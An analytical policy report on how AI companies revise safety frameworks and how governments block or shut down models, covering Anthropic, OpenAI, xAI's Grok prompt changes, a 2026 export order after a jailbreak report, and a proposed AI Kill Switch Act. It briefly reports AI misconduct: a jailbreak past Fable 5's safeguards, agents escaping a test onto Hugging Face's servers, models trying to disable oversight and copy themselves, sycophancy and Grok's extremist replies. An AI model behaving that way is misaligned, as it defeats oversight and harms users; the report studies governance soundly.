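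Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the new policy, told *TIME* that he welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but worried that danger might now rise gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm. On paper, the old policy had such moments, because crossing a threshold obliged Anthropic to stop until its safeguards were ready. Under the new one, the company publishes a report every three to six months arguing that the benefits of its models justify their risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, points out that this lets the company signal that the industry's risks are unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed.

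The rewrite added a requirement that both the board and the Trust approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends largely on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. The Trust can therefore veto one use of the policy, but Anthropic need only consult the Trust to change the policy itself, including the clause that grants the veto.

Anthropic published four more versions by 8 July, at intervals of 37, 27, 27 and 43 days. A compulsory 30-day wait would have been awkward, since the company would twice have finished a new version before the previous one took effect. Some of the changes also made the policy stricter, and there is little reason to delay changes like that. In April, for example, Anthropic let the Trust request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers.

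A company could apply the waiting period only to changes that loosen its rules, but someone other than the people who wrote the changes would need to decide which ones those are. The July version, for example, required Anthropic to disclose when it had removed material from a public report, but reduced the number of employees guaranteed to see a full report from everyone with ordinary clearance to at least 200. It also revised the threshold for AI that automates AI research, a change Anthropic presents as a clarification.

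### Lowering safeguards because a rival did

OpenAI's revision of April 2025 introduced a clause about competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". The actual clause is about safeguards. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger, but only if it

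- can rigorously confirm what the rival has done,
- judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- stays more protective than the rival and shares information to support that claim.

These are real limits, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and it can acknowledge a change at the same time as making it. The last condition also ties its safeguards to those of the competitor with the weakest ones. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of ten, with OpenAI at eight and another company at six. If a third company released a similar model with a score of two, OpenAI could drop to three, and so could the other company if it had the same clause. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but once a dangerous model is available, a company can easily persuade itself that releasing another adds little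 risk.

Google DeepMind was vaguer in its framework of February 2025, writing that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Anthropic's current policy instead lists cases in which its competitors' position requires it to be more careful. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with models that capable have strong safeguards, Anthropic will match or exceed them.

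The argument for all these clauses is that one company's restraint achieves little when others release the same capability. That doesn't require the company to lower its safeguards immediately. Waiting two weeks after a rival's launch could cost the company revenue, but it harms nobody outside the company, and it would give outsiders time to check whether the rival's safeguards were as weak as the company believed.

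The same revision of OpenAI's framework drew other objections. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments, because the framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, which developers have adapted with further training. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible, but concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment", partly because OpenAI didn't specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. OpenAI also gave safety drills a lower priority, preferring to have testers attack its safeguards continuously.

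### When practice changes before the text

OpenAI's framework has a level called Critical, for models that could create entirely new routes to severe harm. The company had to halt development of such a model until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. In April 2025 it had not yet specified them, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Eleven days later OpenAI was still rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was Critical. It still linked to the April 2025 framework.

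OpenAI had tightened its practice in the meantime. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company required its strictest security for Astra and monitored the model whenever it used tools. Some of Astra's training and testing met the new requirements, and much of the rest stayed paused.

Staff were right to add protection without waiting for a new document. But OpenAI had now set out its most important safeguards in blog posts, outside the procedure for amending the framework. It could presumably relax them the same way, without anyone having to record a change to the rules.

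A company can also weaken a rule by reassigning the people who apply it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts that the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A reorganisation of that kind would not require a new version of the framework, so it would not appear in a changelog.

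### Three bad changes to Grok's prompt

xAI's problems with Grok in 2025 arose from much smaller texts. In February users found that the chatbot's system prompt told it to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and the company reversed it.

The unauthorized change of 14 May caused Grok to insert claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, such as baseball. xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It also said it would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems missed.

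The second remedy was the most important because xAI already had a review process and somebody had got around it. An engineer can ignore a rule at 3 a.m., so the rule needs software that blocks unreviewed changes. xAI announced the remedies after two failures of the same kind in three months.

Late on 7 July xAI updated the code that fed instructions to Grok's account on X. The faulty instructions described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct and told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok answered extremist posts with extremist replies, and over the next day it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched off the account's text replies and later apologised, saying the instructions had been active for 16 hours. It removed the old code and published the new prompt.

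xAI did not describe this change as unauthorized, so a stronger lock on the prompt would probably not have prevented it. The company needed a better test and somebody to stop the update sooner. The round-the-clock team it had promised in May either didn't notice the replies quickly or couldn't act on them quickly, and 16 hours is a long time for a fault that anyone on X could see.

Publishing the prompts did help outsiders see what xAI had changed. Shortly before the episode, xAI had added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Journalists could find that line in the published prompt and see xAI delete it on 8 July, but they could not see it before it was in use. Even with a day's notice, they might not have predicted the result, because an instruction to match a post's tone sounds harmless. A 24-hour hold would have been more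 useful if xAI had used it to test the new instructions on a few thousand recent posts, including hostile ones.

xAI's safety framework offered no help. The draft it published in February 2025 applied only to future models that were not yet in development, and the company missed its own deadline of 10 May for a final version, four days before the South Africa episode. The version it published in August concentrated on catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and on loss of control. A prompt that makes a chatbot repeat a political claim or praise Hitler fits neither category well, although the person who can slip in such a prompt could also slip in a more dangerous one.

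### Revising a model specification

OpenAI first published its model specification, the Model Spec, in May 2024. It releases revisions as dated versions and keeps the old ones online, so anyone can compare them. In 2025 it surveyed about a thousand people in different countries on how models should behave, and made some changes in response. Anthropic replaced Claude's constitution in January 2026. It expects to keep revising the document, and asks outside experts and Claude for comments. Neither company has to publish a draft or wait before adopting a new version.

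A waiting period for changes to a company's model specification would not necessarily delay a change in the model, so a useful notice would have to cover training as well as the text. When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, its Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy. New training had made the model break that rule without any amendment to it. A company can also rewrite its specification today and train a model on it months later.

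To catch unannounced changes of this kind, Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for several problems, including training that is inconsistent with the published constitution. It also recommends that, across the industry, even a company's chief executive should be unable to get around its internal rules on using the most capable models. This would prevent someone from secretly training a model to serve one person, but Anthropic could still change the constitution openly and then train on the new version.

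Companies can also move a subject from one document to another. In April 2025 OpenAI removed the risk of models manipulating people from its Preparedness Framework and said it would address that risk through the Model Spec and its usage policies. In May 2026 it included harmful manipulation as one of four risks in the Frontier Governance Framework, though it calls its approach there exploratory. The European Union's Code of Practice requires companies to assess this risk, so OpenAI could not leave it out of a document meant to satisfy the Code.

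Some people want an outside body to settle disputes about what a specification means. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri has proposed that the public help write constitutions for AI, and that AI courts apply them to cases and build precedents for training. Meta's Oversight Board is the nearest existing model. It can overrule the company on individual Facebook and Instagram posts, but its policy recommendations are advisory. A similar board for chatbots could decide whether a contested answer followed the specification, but the company could still amend the specification after losing a case. To prevent that, the board would need a say in amendments, or at least enough notice to object before they took effect.

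### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to review their published safety frameworks every year. If a company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

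This is disclosure after the event. A company could weaken a rule on 1 March, release a model under the weaker rule on 2 March and explain itself on 31 March. It would have met its duty to publish, though the model had been in use for four weeks. The duty to justify the change still has some value, because a company that expects to defend its reasons in public may drop the weakest ones. But it gives nobody the power to cancel the change before it takes effect, as a timelock might.

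The law may also not cover the most important documents. OpenAI's framework for SB 53 is the Frontier Governance Framework, but OpenAI (2026) presents a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, as the foundation for its own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also has separate compliance documents for SB 53. If the duty to publish changes applies only to the legal version, a company could weaken its more ambitious voluntary rules without having to justify this to California. Publishing false statements about those rules could still violate other laws.

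Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice must give the European AI Office their full safety framework, and any update to it, within five business days of confirming it. They must also keep a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. They have to publish only a summary, and only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only its safety and security chapter. Regulators can question a bad change within about a week, but the Code doesn't require the company to wait for their answer.

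OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, advance notice of significant changes to its corporate governance. This was one of the terms she announced when the company restructured in October 2025, which it could not do if she objected. The requirement is closer to a waiting period, since she would learn of a change beforehand and could go to court. OpenAI would presumably have to tell her before abolishing the board's Safety and Security Committee. A decision to lower the safeguards for a particular model would probably not count as a change in corporate governance.

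## What happened when the US government blocked two AI models in June 2026?

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to withdraw two models from all users three days after releasing them.

The models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, are versions of one underlying model. Anthropic says only the most skilled human experts can match it at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations to use in defending computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public, and classifiers blocked requests that looked dangerous.

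### From the letter to the restoration

Most of these dates come from two Anthropic posts, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. Eastern time | The letter arrives, and both models go offline for everyone within hours |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
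| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

The order applied only to foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

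### Is using a model an export?

The letter was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls, uses these letters to tell a single company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the requirement applies at once, without the public notice and comments involved in making a new rule. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

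The letter relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this odd, since the order covered nearly every foreigner in the world. The letter also cited a law that allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies. Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Commerce whether it had first followed the interagency and public notice process in the same law and, if not, on what basis it could skip that process (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

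The harder legal problem is whether anything left the country. When someone in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, the model's weights stay on the company's computers and only the answer crosses the border. A "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts under the rules as an export to that person's home country. But the bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the existing rules clearly covered it.

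Commerce could answer in two ways. First, it could argue that access to a model may eventually give away some of the technology, because a rival laboratory can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, a practice called distillation. Second, it could argue that the replies themselves might count as controlled technology if they help someone build a cyberweapon. Harvard Law Review doubts both arguments. It doubts the first because the rules exempt compiled software, even though a skilled person can laboriously work out its source code. It doubts the second because the letter restricted the models, not particular replies.

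The government's case was strongest for foreign employees who handle the weights directly. But Rozenshtein points out that barring them could have kept out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the order a week later, before any court had ruled on these questions.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Both sides agree that the order followed a report of a jailbreak that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The report came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

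David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, gave the government's side. He said a trusted partner had shown a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. In his view, Anthropic put its consumer product ahead of safety, and export controls were a last resort.

Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen the technique find a few minor, known flaws. In a later post, it said that Fable 5 had also, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced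 the same demonstration.

Those tests are specific enough for others to repeat, and the government has published nothing comparable. But they cover only what Amazon's researchers obtained, not what a determined attacker might have obtained by developing the trick further. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's testers seem to have had a better opinion of Fable 5 than its leaders did.

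Sacks's account of the alleged refusal has some support. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The two accounts may therefore describe the same conversation, in which officials who thought the danger was grave asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, and Anthropic declined because it thought the danger was minor. A written request with a deadline would have shown what the government asked for and what evidence it offered.

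### No published standard, and one department in charge

The letter named a danger but did not say how large it had to be to justify a block. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the concern. Another developer could not have learned from it which jailbreaks would lead to a block. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, argues that if strong cyber abilities justified the order, other companies with similar models should have received letters too. Rozenshtein mentions reports that the government had no plans to send them letters.

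Anthropic has since proposed a scale for jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily people can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. Based on Anthropic's test results, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same. A scale like this would have given both sides definite criteria to argue about. But it would restrict the companies writing it, so a government would want its own testers to do the scoring.

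Lutnick signed the letter, and no other department had to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review. S&P Global (2026) reports that the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but "is informed" letters don't need their approval. After The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised the problem with the White House, Kessler denied that the decision was based on a phone call and said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks.

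Commerce could therefore decide that there was a danger, impose the block and decide when Anthropic had done enough to end it. The Roman rule that a consul could not appoint himself dictator was meant to separate these powers. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that the government's new testing process did not yet exist, and that President Trump's executive order of 2 June had given Commerce only a consultative role in designing it.

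### A block on everyone, until further notice

The order was about as broad as it could be for one company's newest models. A narrower order could have required Anthropic to block the behavior in Amazon's report, which is roughly what the company's new classifier now does. It could also have exempted Mythos 5. That model's users already had the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block, so a trick for getting past those safeguards had little bearing on it. Commerce may have worried about the foreign organisations among those users, but in that case it could have suspended only their access.

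Commerce did make such distinctions when it partly relaxed the order on 26 June. The new letter, which Reddie (2026) quotes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, dropped the licence requirement for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bove puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

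The original order had no end date and applied "until further notice", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NewsTimes (2026). If Commerce had done nothing, the models would have stayed offline for foreigners indefinitely, whereas ZKsync's freezes end automatically. If the order had expired after a week, say, Commerce would have had to explain why the danger remained.

Commerce also obtained commitments from Anthropic in return for ending the block. According to 9to5Mac, Lutnick's letter of 30 June said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for future releases, and to report malicious activity. A licence requirement does not let officials directly change a model or a company's rules, but an official who can keep a product off the market indefinitely can bargain for new rules.

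Anthropic probably didn't mind these terms much, because it had worked with the government on testing for almost two years and wanted to do more. Another company might face worse terms. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) warns that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model says as a condition of release.

Nobody outside the executive branch had to review the order while it was in force. Anthropic could have sued but chose to negotiate. The four House members asked for answers by 26 June, including who would decide when to restore access, but they could not require a reply. Kessler testified after access was restored. Canada's government, by contrast, had to ask parliament to confirm its 2022 emergency declaration.

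### Was the order worth its cost?

Officials had good reason to want a power they could use quickly. They had a report of a working bypass in a model whose full abilities Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, and they could hardly know within a day how much the bypass would let an attacker do. A mistaken block can be reversed, as this one was, but nobody can take back an answer once an attacker has it. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants this done through a fair process set out in law. The Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

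This justifies a block of a few days better than one of 18 days. Once investigators had time to test other models, the main question was whether blocking Fable 5 prevented any harm. If attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5, the block prevented almost none, however quickly the government acted.

The block also harmed people trying to prevent attacks. Frazier reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, told The Wall Street Journal that the kind of information Amazon's researchers had obtained is far more valuable to defenders than to attackers. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. The new classifier also has a lasting drawback, because it blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

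In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado reports that British lawmakers noted the shutdown cut off hospitals, businesses and research groups. These users had been able to use Fable 5 for three days at most, so few can have depended on it completely. The same order a year after release would have done much more harm. Maldonado expects careful buyers to split their work among several suppliers from now on, and some foreign customers to prefer Chinese models that they can run themselves and that American officials cannot switch off.

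She proposes a procedure that software companies already use for security flaws. The government would disclose a jailbreak to the developer in confidence, set a deadline for fixing it, and escalate only if the fix failed. This would also avoid discouraging warnings, because a company that finds a weakness in a partner's model may hesitate to report it if everyone could lose access to the model as a result.

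If Sacks is right, Anthropic had already refused a chance to fix the problem. Even then, the government could have started by blocking one behavior. A complete block without a deadline for repair makes more sense when an attack is under way or when the jailbreak gives access to a wide range of dangerous abilities.

### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label

Anthropic was already in court over another urgent national security measure. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had demanded that it let the military use Claude for "all lawful uses". The company refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to agree. At 3:47 p.m. that day, Trump announced that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology.

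Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage. He used two different laws, so two courts heard the challenges. A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). An appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for the government by two votes to one (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

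| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a security risk | A "slim" record, mostly one four-page memo | "Ample support" |
| Reason for the designation | Retaliation for criticising the government | A contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
| Chance to respond | None beforehand, and no urgency to excuse that | Prompt notice and a fair chance to contest it |

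Lin's finding on urgency is the most relevant to emergency powers. A government may sometimes act before hearing the other side, but only if it can't wait. Lin noted that right after the measures, the department was still negotiating a contract, writing that "we are very close here". A few days earlier, Hegseth had threatened to use a different law to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. The department also gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026), so it had time to hold a hearing first.

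The D.C. Circuit majority thought the president and the defense secretary should balance the risks. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation then under way. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the designation on similar grounds. He accepts that a company may criticise the department and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. That objection is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker one for Hegseth's directive of 27 February, which banned defense contractors from doing even unrelated business with Anthropic.

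On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree.

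Courts would have struggled to review the June order in the 18 days it lasted. The D.C. Circuit took four weeks just to refuse Anthropic's emergency request to suspend the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The earlier feud also made the government's motives in June harder to judge. Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, while the administration's allies denied any connection to the feud. A published standard would have helped because outsiders could have checked whether Fable 5 met it.

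### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. It said the government had asked for this and knew who the partners were. Sam Altman called the limited release "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, 12 days after the limited release, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

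The Center for American Progress argues that the government now runs a de facto licensing system, even though Trump's executive order expressly declined to create one. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't cooperate. Companies that have just seen a competitor lose its two best models have more reason to comply with a government request.

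OpenAI could still have refused and made the government issue an order, which a court might have struck down. A licensing law would remove that choice, but it would normally also set out what an applicant has to show, how long officials may take and where to appeal. The current arrangement gives the government much of the control that licensing would, without those protections for companies. The administration reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" for new models in early August but did not publish it.

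People who support government control of AI can make this criticism too. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. At Kessler's hearing, Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". He may be right about slow rules that apply to every model, but a short public rule on when the bureau will send such a letter would not slow the bureau down in an emergency.

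### The request to pause cryptography research

In the next reported intervention, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and helps protect American networks, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their unreleased research on cryptography. It wanted a small team that coordinates with the agency to do any further research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the New York Times story of 3 December, which said the agency had made the request weeks earlier.

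VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the two companies and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the work. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat.

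Secrecy is easier to defend here than in June, because publishing the details could help attackers before anyone has replaced the vulnerable systems. A pause also doesn't take service away from hospitals or other customers. But it may delay the discovery of further weaknesses that defenders need to know about, and it doesn't slow researchers in other countries. The NSA also has mixed interests, since it breaks codes and might find new weaknesses useful.

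VandeHei approves of the cooperation but compares the NSA's wider role to "a secret regulatory regime". He reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. Accounts differ on how firm the cryptography request was. Faisal writes that the agency "asked", while Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, writes that it told the companies to stop and was considering tighter restrictions. An order could at least be challenged in court, but this request was unpublished, and it isn't clear whether all the companies complied. The government could keep the mathematics secret and still tell a congressional committee which companies it had asked to stop, and for how long.

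## What emergency powers and mandatory waits are proposed or enacted for AI?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic because Congress had never passed a law on shutting down AI models. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on the subject.

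### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. A company must comply if it runs such a system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

That last condition could exempt the newest and most capable models if regulators treat each model as a separate system. A model released in June 2026, for example, earned nothing in 2025, so the law would not cover it until at least January 2027. If regulators treat everything a company sells under one name as a single system, this gap mostly disappears. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the law's passage, and could settle the question then.

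Within the same 90 days, the department would have to write rules requiring companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from answering, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The department would also have to consider whether to require milder options, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version, and whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

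### When the government could give an order

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The secretary would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. There are four kinds of covered incident:

- somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down,
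- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage,
- the system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or
- people lose control of the system, meaning that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires any harm, so the secretary could act on a warning sign such as a model evading its monitors. The fourth is so broad that, read literally, it might include a chatbot that flatters users after its developer has told it not to. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

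According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the secretary could shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text requires that an incident has already happened. If testers found that a model reliably explains how to make a biological weapon, but it hadn't hidden anything or disobeyed anyone, the secretary probably couldn't order it offline. Officials might then use export controls again, because the bill doesn't prevent it.

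A company that receives an order must carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Preserving the weights lets the company restart the model later. After the company confirms compliance, the department must verify it through an audit, an inspection or similar means. Verification could help with the problem OpenAI had in July, when it found one more version of its models six days after reporting that it had shut them all down.

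The bill says that the required action "may include" the shutdown measures it lists, so the secretary might also be able to demand something else, such as retraining the model or changing the company's safety framework. A court might not allow that, but Congress could settle the matter by limiting orders to the listed measures.

### How a company could challenge an order

If the secretary issues an order at 9 a.m. on a Monday, the company has until 9 a.m. on Wednesday to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary then has five days to answer. Under the bill, silence until the following Monday counts as a refusal. A company could therefore lose a week's business without receiving a reason for the refusal or having anyone other than the secretary review the order.

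The company can also ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order if it files within 60 days. The bill gives the court no deadline, and the same court took four weeks just to refuse to suspend the Pentagon's label on Anthropic. Only the company can seek this review, so a hospital that relied on the model would depend on the company to sue.

An order has no end date, so the model stays off unless someone acts. The secretary must report to Congress on the incident, the actions ordered and the company involved, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require Congress to vote.

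Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million, in each case after notice and the opportunity for a hearing. At the higher rate, a company that only just met the revenue test would lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days. A much larger company could afford to defy the order for longer, though the department could also ask the attorney general to take it to court.

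### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

Lieu's office says the bill deals with the problems behind both the Hugging Face break-in and the June order. The bill's text makes both claims doubtful.

A covered incident must take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling that test an "internal evaluation".

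The government could reply that the test legally ended once the agents got out. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could say that its agents were still working on the task it had set them. Both readings are reasonable, which is a serious fault in a law that officials would need to apply within hours.

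California's SB 53 has a narrower exclusion. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around controls, unless it does so in an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior. If a model deceived its developer in this way during a test of hacking skill, the developer would still have to report it. Similar wording in the federal bill would exempt ordinary safety tests but still cover a test that got out of control.

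Even if the bill had applied, it would have done little to help Hugging Face. OpenAI began stopping its tests on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended, without being ordered to. The bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, so the department might not have heard about this one until early August.

The case against Fable 5 meets the bill's conditions even less well. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, but neither side has described a real attack that used it. If there was no covered incident, the secretary could not have given an order under the bill, however worried officials were. The bill would not have replaced the power that Commerce used, though some people would count its incident requirement as a strength, since the evidence of danger was disputed.

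### Arguments over the off switch

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, says no law guarantees that companies can shut down a system that escapes their control. Another supporter, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which works on dangers from AI, says models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to other servers. Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut systems down.

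These arguments are stronger for requiring companies to keep an off switch than for letting a cabinet secretary use it. Congress could pass the bill's off-switch requirement without giving the secretary that power. The argument for giving the secretary the power is that a company may refuse to stop a profitable model, as the government says Anthropic did in June.

In Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, TJ Marlin, whose company Guardrail Technologies sells AI security software, supports such a law in principle but gives several reasons for caution. "Detection is the real bottleneck," he said. People can't shut down an agent they haven't detected, and the records of OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents support his point. He also cautions that shutting down an agent doesn't undo what it has done, such as leaving itself a way back into somebody else's network, and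 that an American order can't stop criminals from running foreign or openly published models on their own computers.

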